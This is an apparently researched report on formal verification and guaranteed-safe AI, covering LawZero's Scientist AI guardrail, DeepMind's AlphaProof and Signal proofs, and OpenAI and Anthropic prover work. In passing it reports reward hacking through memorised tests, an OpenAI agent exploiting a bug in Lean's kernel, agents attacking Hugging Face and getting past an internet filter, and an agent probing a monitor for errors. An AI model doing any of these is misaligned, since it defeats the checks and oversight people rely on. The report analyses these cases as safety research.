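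Most frontier labs are building agents, AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions. Bengio wants to build Scientist AI, a system that only makes predictions. For example, before another company's agent ran a command that might destroy a hospital's records, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of that harm and block the command if the estimate was above a chosen threshold. It would be a kind of gatekeeper that relies on a probability estimate rather than a proof.

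The ideal version of that estimate comes from Bayesian statistics. Let $\theta$ be a theory of how the world works, $D$ the training data and $a$ the proposed action. Then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, \theta)$$

Each theory predicts how likely the action is to cause harm, and each prediction counts in proportion to how well the data support its theory. Nobody can list every possible theory, so LawZero has to train a neural network to approximate the weighted total.

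An average of this kind can hide a serious danger. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent given the data, and predict chances of harm of 0.1, 1 and 50 per cent respectively. The average is about 0.7 per cent, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 per cent would allow the action. Dalrymple's Open Agency plan would have used the worst of the three estimates and blocked it. But if the set of theories is wide enough, at least one will predict disaster from almost any action, so a guardrail that always used the worst estimate would block nearly everything. A compromise is to use the worst estimate among theories that the data still make reasonably plausible, but somebody must then decide how plausible a theory has to be to count.

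An agent that acts often also needs a lower threshold, because small risks add up over many actions, just as errors in a world model do.

#### The formal argument of 2026

LawZero's most relevant publication so far is a theoretical paper from summer 2026, which it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes LawZero's system as a "non-agentic AI built to watch, judge, and block" other models.

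The paper addresses the worry that a very capable predictor might develop goals of its own. A model that learns by imitating people's writing may also learn to flatter, persuade or protect itself, because people do those things. According to the summary on Yoshua Bengio's website, Scientist AI would instead learn from "epistemically contextualized" statements, which roughly means that the training data distinguish facts from people's claims. A web page that describes the Earth as flat would teach the model that a person wrote those words, not that they are true. The paper argues that a predictor trained this way could honestly predict what agents will do, and what will follow, without choosing its answers to achieve a goal.

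If the argument holds, the guardrail would have no reason to co-operate with the agent it was watching, which would remove an important weakness of using one AI to watch another. But its predictions could still be inaccurate, because a real network only approximates the Bayesian ideal. Its errors may be largest in unfamiliar situations, where people would most need a warning. An agent under pressure to get its actions approved might also find those errors through repeated attempts.

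LawZero's job advertisement *Mathematical Scientist for AI Safety Research* describes its goal as AI with "probabilistic safety guarantees, under finite data and compute constraints", which is more ambitious than a good estimate of the probability of harm. To reach level 9 for verifiers on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, LawZero would need to prove an upper limit on that probability, which means proving a limit on the network's own error. Without that proof, Scientist AI could still be a very useful monitor, but people would have to judge it by testing. In September 2026 LawZero was still developing the system.

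#### Money, staff and computing

LawZero's early money came from philanthropists. The Gates Foundation gave a grant in August 2025, which LawZero (2025) said would support work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. Other backers include Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

Governments then became much more important. In February 2026 Canada signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which was starting a campaign to grow to more than 200 people (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). The same month, a joint declaration by Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of co-operation (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*). On 16 September the two countries announced the funding, with C$150 million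 from Canada and €100 million from Germany (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). LawZero (2026) describes the total as "up to" C$300 million, or roughly US$215 million.

That is about seven times LawZero's initial funding and nearly three times the budget of ARIA's programme. Seven months from letter of intent to announcement was fairly quick for two governments, but slow for a field whose best models change several times a year.

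LawZero's staff grew more slowly than its funding. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero had about 40 people in July 2026. Sam Ramadori, its co-president, expected to have 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually. Bengio's reputation must help with recruitment, as does LawZero's origin in Mila, the large Montreal AI institute he founded.

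LawZero is a non-profit partly so that it can resist pressure from markets and governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. It now gets most of its known funding from two governments, whose ministers talk about national sovereignty and good jobs as well as safety. The plan already reflects these interests, with a new office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada supplied by two Canadian companies. These interests won't necessarily distort the research, but a government that pays for sovereign AI may eventually want a popular national model more than a cautious guardrail, and LawZero would find it hard to refuse its largest donors.

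### Can a non-profit train a frontier model?

LawZero has said that it will spend most of its money on computing, which will be difficult to combine with its hiring plans. At the Great Refactor's average of $325,000 per person, a staff of 100 would cost about $98 million over three years, leaving roughly $117 million of LawZero's US$215 million for everything else. A staff of 300 would use up the full amount in a little over two years, even with no spending on computing.

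If LawZero did spend $117 million on computing, and an advanced processor cost $2.50 an hour, it could run about 1,800 processors continuously for three years. That would be generous for a university, but the largest AI companies have hundreds of thousands. NVIDIA, which makes the processors, has donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) calls "essential" for training and evaluating parts of Scientist AI at scale. Donations could give LawZero more computing than its budget allows, but probably not the hundred times more it would need to match those companies.

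Investors can provide far more. In March 2026 Advanced Machine Intelligence, a commercial start-up less than three months old, raised $1.03 billion, almost five times what Canada and Germany promised LawZero, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). OpenAI faced the same funding problem as a non-profit and created a profit-making company in 2019 to raise money for computing. A non-profit could train a frontier model if governments gave it billions of dollars, but nobody has yet offered that much.

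LawZero may not need to. It plans first to build a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models, and it hopes to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. Catherine Saine, who runs its operations, told Patriquin that it might "maybe at the end" produce a completely new model. LawZero could start the guardrail from a model somebody else has trained, which would save most of the cost. But the guardrail might then inherit the tendencies that Bengio wants to avoid, so LawZero would have to show that further training removes them.

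The size of the guardrail needed depends on the task. A small model can probably detect when an agent is about to delete a database, but detecting that a proposed protein is a disguised toxin may require nearly as much knowledge of biology as the model that designed it has. Predicting harm has no shortcut comparable to a small proof checker. A weaker guardrail could stay safe by blocking whatever it couldn't assess, but customers would then have a strong reason to switch it off.

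The cheaper course for a crash programme is to give a non-profit like LawZero enough money for theory and medium-sized experiments, and to negotiate access to a frontier model for the largest tests. A funder could release money for bigger training runs in stages. Before each new stage, LawZero would have to show that the guardrail's estimates stayed accurate on actions unlike any in its training data, and when an outside team tried to fool it.

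## A frontier-lab team: Google DeepMind's AlphaProof

Google DeepMind trains its own frontier models, so it doesn't have to negotiate for access to one. In 2024 its prover AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. In November 2026 a successor proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app. Between those two results, DeepMind's researchers found that an ordinary language model could do much of what they had built AlphaProof to do.

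### Practising on 80 million problems

Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues at DeepMind published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025. The system uses reinforcement learning, making many attempts, receiving a reward when one succeeds, and adjusting to make similar successes more likely. This requires a huge number of problems, and people had written far too few in Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind overcame the shortage through autoformalisation, and AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems.

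Some of those translations must have been wrong, but this does little harm in training. If a translation leaves out the word "positive", the result is a different problem, and the kernel can still check whether a proof of it is valid. The same mistake in a safety specification would be serious, because the proof would guarantee the wrong property.

AlphaProof then searches for proofs. Suppose the goal is to show that $n(n+1)$ is even for every whole number $n$. The prover might choose a tactic that splits the goal into cases for even and odd $n$. Lean then returns two smaller goals, and the prover chooses a tactic for each. The proof is complete when no goals remain. With ten plausible tactics at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences of 20 steps, so the prover has to learn which choices are worth exploring.

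The reward for an attempt is simple:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the kernel accepts a complete proof} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A persuasive argument with a gap in it earns no reward. On very hard problems, this all-or-nothing reward leaves the prover with almost nothing to learn from. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a thousand attempts have only a 0.1 per cent chance of producing any reward. AlphaProof therefore trains further while working on the problem. It starts from the fully trained prover and practises on the problem together with a set of variants, which might be special cases or weaker results. If a variant has a 1 per cent chance of success, a thousand attempts should produce about ten proofs. The prover learns from those and returns to the original problem with a better chance of solving it.

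### Four problems in 2024

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, which Google DeepMind (2025) describes as the silver-medal standard. LocalCharts' *The Age of Proofs is over* was more sceptical, because the system apparently took up to three days on some problems, while human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. It also pointed out that Olympiad problems have fairly short solutions and need no complicated new definitions.

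The 2024 result is now mainly of historical interest, because a general DeepMind model, Gemini Deep Think, reached the gold-medal standard a year later. The contest's coordinators graded its answers.

DeepMind now works on both formal and informal proof. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Aletheia, a research agent that writes mathematics in ordinary language and uses a second component to look for flaws in it. Aletheia can report that it has failed, which saves researchers time. But human experts still have to check informal proofs, according to Aarhus University, where one of DeepMind's co-authors works. An agent like Aletheia could suggest the idea for a safety proof, but a gatekeeper would need a formal version.

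### A simpler agent does nearly as well

AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind presented in May 2026, attempted 353 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* puts the computing cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 each, the 353 attempts would have cost about $106,000. That is nearly $12,000 per solved problem, which is still cheap for questions mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

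DeepMind tested four versions of the system. In the simplest, copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro write proof steps, Lean's compiler checks them, and the copies use any error messages in their next attempt. In the second, the copies can also call AlphaProof to fill in missing pieces of a proof. In the third, the copies share a pool of partial proofs, which a smaller model ranks using a rating system like the one for chess players. DeepMind used the full version, which combines all these features, on the Erdős problems.

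The researchers later tested the other versions on the nine problems the full version had solved, a choice that favoured the full version. The simplest version still proved all nine, although it cost more on the hardest. The researchers see a general shift "from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops". By 2026, anyone who could pay for a good language model and download Lean had a reasonable substitute for a pipeline with 80 million training problems, which would have looked like a lasting advantage two years earlier.

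Nexus left 344 of the Erdős problems unsolved. The Russian article *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) reports that Nexus's results vary widely between attempts and that it still cannot solve problems requiring extensive new theory. The second limit matters more for guaranteed-safe AI, which still lacks a common modelling language. Specialists will probably have to create most of that language before provers can do much with it.

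DeepMind also maintains a growing public collection of mathematical statements in Lean, described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). Many are open problems, and others have informal proofs that an AI can try to formalise. The maintainers pass new definitions on to Mathlib and keep fixed versions of the test set so that people can compare provers fairly. This shared infrastructure is useful and costs much less than training a model.

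### Signal's code, down to the machine instructions

Signal's encryption code is a better test of what a safety programme needs, because people rely on it every day and it was not written to be easy to prove correct. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced on 10 November, in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, that agents called AlphaProof Code had verified the code's core protections.

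Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how the team produced the proof. The team first chose what to cover and wrote instructions for several kinds of agent. The agents then described in Lean how an Arm processor carries out each instruction, how its memory works and how Linux runs a program. Next, people and agents wrote specifications of what Signal's encryption should achieve. About 1.2 million lines of Lean covered the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million connected it to the compiled program.

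The proof covers the instructions the processor runs, so users don't have to trust the compiler that produced them. Amazon's engineers, by contrast, rely on tests to check that the program they ship matches their Lean model of Cedar.

The verification took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents marked 1 per cent of the codebase for people to examine. If that means 1 per cent of the Lean code, people had about 65,000 lines to examine. One person reading 500 lines a day would need 130 working days, and eight people would need just over three weeks. HeadTopics' *Google DeepMind、Signalプロトコルの機械コードを数か月で形式的検証済み* names eight researchers and says there were others, so careful reading could have filled much of the four weeks.

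Even 20 people working full-time for four weeks would have put in only about 1.5 person-years, compared with 22.7 for seL4 and its tools. This comparison understates DeepMind's effort because it leaves out the years spent developing Gemini and its earlier provers. But another team that could rent such agents would not have to repeat that work.

To check that the method could detect faults, the researchers put two old bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is reassuring, but the researchers already knew about both bugs, and the result is weaker evidence that the method would detect faults that violate a property nobody has specified.

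The proof has other limits. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that it covers a small program built around Signal's library for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that readers have to trust, and assumes the lowest-level cryptographic components behave as described. The proof would not stop somebody from adding code to the app that copied messages after decrypting them.

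The researchers told Tom's Hardware's readers much the same thing that LocalCharts had predicted in its title two years earlier: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They spent most of their effort on specifications. Signal was a favourable case because its designers had already published detailed descriptions of the protocol, but the team still found that writing specifications for the real code severely tested the published literature. Hospitals and power grids have no comparable descriptions to start from.

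### A limiter and a local grid

DeepMind's work covers the five kinds of work in a guaranteed-safe AI programme very unevenly.

| Kind of work | DeepMind's main contributions |
|---|---|
| Theory and modelling languages | Formal descriptions of a processor and of running programs |
| Proof tools and libraries | *Formal Conjectures*, definitions for Mathlib, and two of its researchers on CSLib's steering committee |
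| AI that writes proofs | AlphaProof, AlphaProof Nexus and AlphaProof Code |
| World models and specifications | A model of an Arm computer, and Signal's security properties |
| Demonstrations on real systems | Compiled Signal code, but no known physical system |

The Signal team wrote a world model, but only of a computer. The processor's makers designed it to follow written rules, so they can say exactly what each instruction should do. Kohli and Chaudhuri hope to apply the approach to the software in medical devices and power grids. Proving a grid's software correct would be valuable, but it is much easier than proving that the grid is safe.

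Suppose the microgrid controller from earlier contains a small program that limits how much power it can request from a wind turbine. In Lean, the program and a theorem about it could look like this:

```lean
def limit (lo hi x : Int) : Int := max lo (min x hi)

theorem limit_in_range (lo hi x : Int) (h : lo ≤ hi) :
    lo ≤ limit lo hi x ∧ limit lo hi x ≤ hi
```

The first line defines the program, which replaces any request $x$ above `hi` with `hi` and any request below `lo` with `lo`. The theorem states that the output always lies between `lo` and `hi`, provided that `lo` does not exceed `hi`. A modern prover should find the proof almost immediately. The theorem is entirely about the program, so proving it doesn't require inspecting a wind turbine.

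Now consider a safety claim about the microgrid itself, that its frequency stays at or above 59.5 Hz after any sudden rise in demand of up to 0.75 MW:

$$\forall d \in D,\ \forall k \ge 0: \quad f_d(k) \ge 59.5\ \text{Hz}$$

Here $D$ is the set of permitted disturbances, and $f_d(k)$ is the frequency at time step $k$ after disturbance $d$. A prover could work on this claim once it had the equations for the generators, the turbines and the controller. It might also find a disturbance that makes the claim false, which would be just as useful to the engineers.

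Those equations still have to come from measurements of the real machines. Engineers also have to decide whether $D$ should include losing a turbine at the same moment that demand rises. The choice of time step matters too, because the claim does not cover a brief dip between two steps. Someone also has to notice that the claim omits voltage.

AI can help with some of this. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes AEGIS, an agent that turns a description of a programming problem into Lean statements about a program. Its developers then freeze the statements so that the proving agent cannot weaken them. Another system, Theo, tests a new definition by trying to prove simple facts that should follow from it (*Turing Agent*, 2026). For the microgrid, an agent could try to prove that $D$ contains the largest jump in demand from last year's records. It would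 fail if $D$ were empty. Such checks catch many mistakes, but engineers still have to know which facts should be true.

### Did it take a frontier lab?

DeepMind's resources probably mattered most in 2024, when few groups could have trained a prover on 80 million problems. Others have since caught up on competition mathematics. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, and that the start-up Axiom's AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12.

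Numina-Lean-Agent is only partly open-source. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes it as Anthropic's Claude Code with additional tools for Lean. Anyone can copy those tools, but the agent relies on a frontier lab's model for most of its reasoning. Kimina-Prover is more independent because outsiders can download its model. Its developers also adopted AlphaProof's technique of training on a problem during the attempt. A programme concerned about losing access to commercial models could pay to keep such a prover up to date, though it would often be weaker than they are.

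*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) warns that leaked information and technical errors can invalidate a prover's overall result, and many agents now have access to the internet. Logical Intelligence reports on its *Aleph Prover* page that its prover solved 94 of 100 software-verification tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 65. A company's comparison of its own product with its rivals' is weak evidence, but the gap suggests that specialised tools may still matter more for software than they did for the nine Erdős problems.

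Work on whole projects is more informative than contest scores. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel moved CompCert, the verified C compiler, into Lean in six weeks. The agents had CompCert's existing proofs to work from, so this was easier than verifying a compiler from scratch. Lean FRO (2026) describes another project, in which researchers used AI to verify part of the checking system for the programming language Move. It took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five or six months without AI.

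One person can now do a good deal too. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) has a single author, who used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to find new results and formalise the proofs in Lean. The author chose the questions, reviewed the work and checked the main definitions. The Signal team divided the labour in roughly the same way on a much larger scale.

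The closest comparison with AlphaProof Code is Signal Shot, a public project by Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO. It also aims to verify Signal's protocol in Lean, but it starts from the Rust source code, which Aeneas translates into Lean. A proof about source code is easier to maintain when the compiler changes, but users have to trust the compiler. DeepMind's proof doesn't require that trust, but each new version of the compiled program needs a new proof. DeepMind announced its result when Signal Shot had only recently started, which suggests that a lab can move faster when it has its own models, plenty of computing and experts on the same team, though it doesn't show that only a lab could have done the work.

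DeepMind put the proofs and related files on GitHub, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026), so other people can check them without Gemini. But they would need Gemini or a comparable model to produce such proofs for another large program. This dependence is tolerable because a proof stays valid even if the company that supplied the prover later raises its prices or withdraws the model.

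A programme therefore has little reason to build another AlphaProof. It could rent several companies' models and spend more on the people who decide what the models should prove. It could also publish a safety counterpart to *Formal Conjectures*, containing claims about power grids, medical devices and laboratory robots that specialists had translated into Lean. Ten specialists at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year. DeepMind and its competitors could then test their provers on those claims at their own expense, as they already do with open problems in mathematics.

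## OpenAI, Anthropic and the proof start-ups: what commercial teams have reason to build

Google DeepMind has strong competitors in formal proof. OpenAI and Anthropic both use their general models to write Lean, Amazon has verified parts of its own services for years, and several start-ups have built their businesses mainly on formal proof. A programme on guaranteed-safe AI could hire such teams instead of building its own. Their recent work suggests which tasks they would take on without outside funding and which they would have to be paid to do.

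### Faster than anyone can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they cover 372 families of results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot.

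About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. Lean's kernel would have rejected that argument. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and noted that only one had been verified in Lean.

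So even a company with a reliable checker, and models that can use it, chose to publish before it had finished checking. In mathematics this wastes some experts' time, but it would do more harm if a company treated safety certificates the same way.

Results with a Lean proof can also mislead. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found they did not match.

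They explain the problem with a small example. The polynomial $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. Suppose somebody tries to prove this by factorising the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The claim is true, but the correct factorisation is $(x+1)(x-1)^2$. When they asked ChatGPT to turn the faulty argument into Lean, it found the right factors and produced a valid proof. Lean accepted this proof, although the written argument was still wrong.

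One lemma in OpenAI's paper limits the size of a function's first $m$ derivatives using $m+4$ derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$, which makes it weaker, and its proof is somewhat different. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

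The same mismatch could arise in a safety certificate, where a regulator would read a written explanation of why a controller is safe while the kernel checked a Lean file. If the explanation and the proof relied on different arguments, the theorem would still hold, but engineers might misjudge which parts of the controller they could change without losing the guarantee.

### Fermat in 11 days, and an outside check in one

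Anthropic's account of its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gives the clearest picture of how much a company can now formalise. Dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days, largely on their own, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The final proof used about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents produced about six billion tokens of output, which would cost $150,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million. That is less than half of what a Lean FRO engineer costs for a year, though it leaves out the text the agents read.

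Anthropic could not have done this so quickly with its own models alone. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records how each theorem depends on the others, so that agents can see what to prove next and reuse what already exists. Anthropic supplied the model and the computing, but university researchers built the platform. Tianyi Peng and Shuze Chen of DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, developed it with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha (DAPLab, 2026). Peng also works at Anthropic.

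In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified the 17-million-line proof a day later. They ran it through Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They worked from an inert export in case the original files contained malicious code.

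This partly answers the objection that a company should not certify its own AI. Outsiders used free tools to check Anthropic's most important claim in a day, without trusting Anthropic or reading most of the proof. They could do this because mathematicians already agreed on what the Riemann Hypothesis says. If a company wrote the safety specification for its own product, the same checkers would confirm only that the product met the company's idea of safety.

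### What companies prove about software

Anthropic has also worked on ordinary software with Theorem, a verification start-up. Fuzz tests feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned existing fuzz tests for open-source libraries into mathematical specifications, then proved that 239 entry points in 123 libraries would not crash under stated conditions. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the proofs apply to compiled machine code and that Rocq, another proof assistant, checked them. The work uncovered faults that testers had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input. So far the method covers only programs that do one thing at a time, in a simulated Linux environment.

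Fuzz tests are a clever source of specifications because somebody has already decided what the program should withstand, but they mostly describe crashes. Another Anthropic study shows how much more an AI can find when told what a program is supposed to do. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of software with 21 known logic errors. In one set of trials the model received only the code, and in the other it also received the rule that the error broke. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports the results.

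| Method | Errors found from the code alone | Errors found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Symbolic execution guided by AI | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing assisted by AI | 0 | 1 |

In the informal proofs, the model tries to argue that the code is correct and looks for where the argument fails. No proof assistant checks the argument. When the model was given the rule, this method went from second best to finding every bug. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of specifications, because the researchers chose each rule knowing that the code broke it. The owner of a real program would have to write hundreds of rules without that hint. The result still supports spending money on specifications, because both sets of trials used the same model.

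AI is getting better at writing specifications for small programs. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, tested Anthropic's Claude Code on a Lean benchmark and judged its specifications "arguably valid" for 98.8 per cent of the problems. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), by a GitHub researcher, describes a workflow that reads a codebase, writes specifications and proves theorems with almost no human labour. The workflow produced over 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The number of theorems is a poor guide to their importance, but finding the bugs was useful regardless.

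Amazon's automated-reasoning group chooses its targets more narrowly. Its customers sometimes want to combine sensitive data without exposing anyone's records, and a service called AWS Clean Rooms lets them do it with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to each answer. In its basic form, a procedure $M$ has this property if

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

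for every set of answers $S$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding somebody's record can make any answer at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, so the answer reveals very little about them. Programmers have often broken this promise by generating the noise carelessly, for example through the rounding that computers do with decimal numbers. Lean FRO staff describe how Jean-Baptiste Tristan's project SampCert proved the noise generators correct in more than 12,000 lines of Lean, using Fourier analysis from Mathlib. The verified code is in use at AWS, and one of its generators runs more than twice as fast as that of a standard library.

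The start-ups have investors to satisfy. Harmonic raised $120 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $1.45 billion, and Axiom had raised $64 million a few weeks earlier. These two rounds alone total more than three times all known philanthropic funding for Lean. Harmonic's prover reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and, by the company's own measurement, solved 96.8 per cent of VERINA, a benchmark for writing programs with proofs. Math Inc.'s agent Gauss formalised a strong form of the prime number theorem in three weeks in 2025, after human experts had spent well over a year on it. Axiom led Lean's formalisation leaderboard in September 2026, with 264 problems solved.

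Some of this work already has customers outside mathematics. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports a blockchain, has used provers from Harmonic and Logical Intelligence to verify cryptographic code written in Rust. Blockchain developers have an unusually good reason to pay for this, because one flaw can let a thief steal money in a transaction that nobody can reverse.

### Why provers improve without public money

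The best argument for using these companies is that they would improve provers anyway. They own the models and the processors, and proof gives them a reward that is hard to cheat, which AI training badly needs.

If a company rewards a model for writing a sorting program that passes tests, the model might learn to recognise the test lists and print the expected answers. That trick fails if the model must instead prove that the program sorts every possible list. Dalrymple made the same point to ARIA when he argued that frontier labs would want the programme's open tools for training.

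The model can still cheat if the specification is poor, since a program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in order". It can also exploit a bug in the checker, as an OpenAI agent did with Lean's kernel. But both weaknesses are easier to repair than a test suite that a model has learned to cheat.

Companies also gain prestige from famous theorems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* says OpenAI and Anthropic have turned mathematics into "an unusual form of marketing". OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. The Lean FRO spends roughly that much in a year. Alpöge's proof came as Anthropic was about to make its stock-market debut, and he asked the chief executive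 whether he could announce the proof.

Nobody has started a similar race to certify a power grid, because few investors would be interested in the result. This lack of interest is the main reason to doubt that commercial teams would produce the world models a safety programme needs.

Companies have released a great deal, but they have kept some of their tools and results closed. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI published complete Lean proofs under an open licence when it announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in August, although the model was not yet available. Anthropic put its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on GitHub. But OpenAI has not named the model behind the 722 manuscripts or published its prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It has also withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills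 theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

Like DeepMind, these companies tend to share finished proofs but keep the system that produced them private. A programme that needed hundreds of new certificates every year would therefore struggle to get them if its supplier lost interest.

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had left and the company had dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. A research contract with a company should therefore name the people and computing power it pays for, and let the funder take the work elsewhere if either disappears.

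### Has anyone guaranteed a deployed AI?

No lab is known to have published a quantitative guarantee about how a deployed general AI system will behave. The proofs from Amazon and DeepMind cover other kinds of system. Amazon's includes a number, $\varepsilon$, and covers software in daily use that adds noise to statistics, while DeepMind's covers the Signal messaging protocol.

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, generates a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. This is a formal guarantee about a large language model, though only about its identity. Without such a proof, a customer cannot tell which model on a company's server replied to a prompt, and an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the public is using. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters.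 A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds to check.

Producing the proofs is much more expensive. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at about 72 times the computing needed simply to run the model. A company could reduce it by proving only a sample. Suppose it secretly used a cheaper model for a fraction $f$ of its replies, and an auditor demanded proofs for $n$ replies chosen at random after the company had sent them. The auditor would catch at least one substitution with probability

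$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If the company used a different model for 1 per cent of its replies, requiring proofs for 500 randomly chosen replies would have a more than 99 per cent chance of detecting it. Regulators could use this quantitative guarantee. However, the proofs would only show which model produced a reply, so a dangerous reply from the right model would also pass.

FlashProve has a problem similar to the Navier–Stokes one. The system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and the team does not guarantee that all three agree. Anthropic was right to admit this, but people still have to compare them by hand.

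### The pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI showed that it would sometimes give up progress for safety. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Press Trust of India reported a broader pause in September, after an agent got past a filter on its internet access. That month OpenAI also called for safety cases before frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

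These events are good evidence of demand for stronger assurance, since a training pause is expensive for a company in a race, but weak evidence of demand for formal proof. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That is a judgement by its own staff, and no formal proof is publicly known to have been part of it. A safety case can rest entirely on tests, monitoring and expert opinion.

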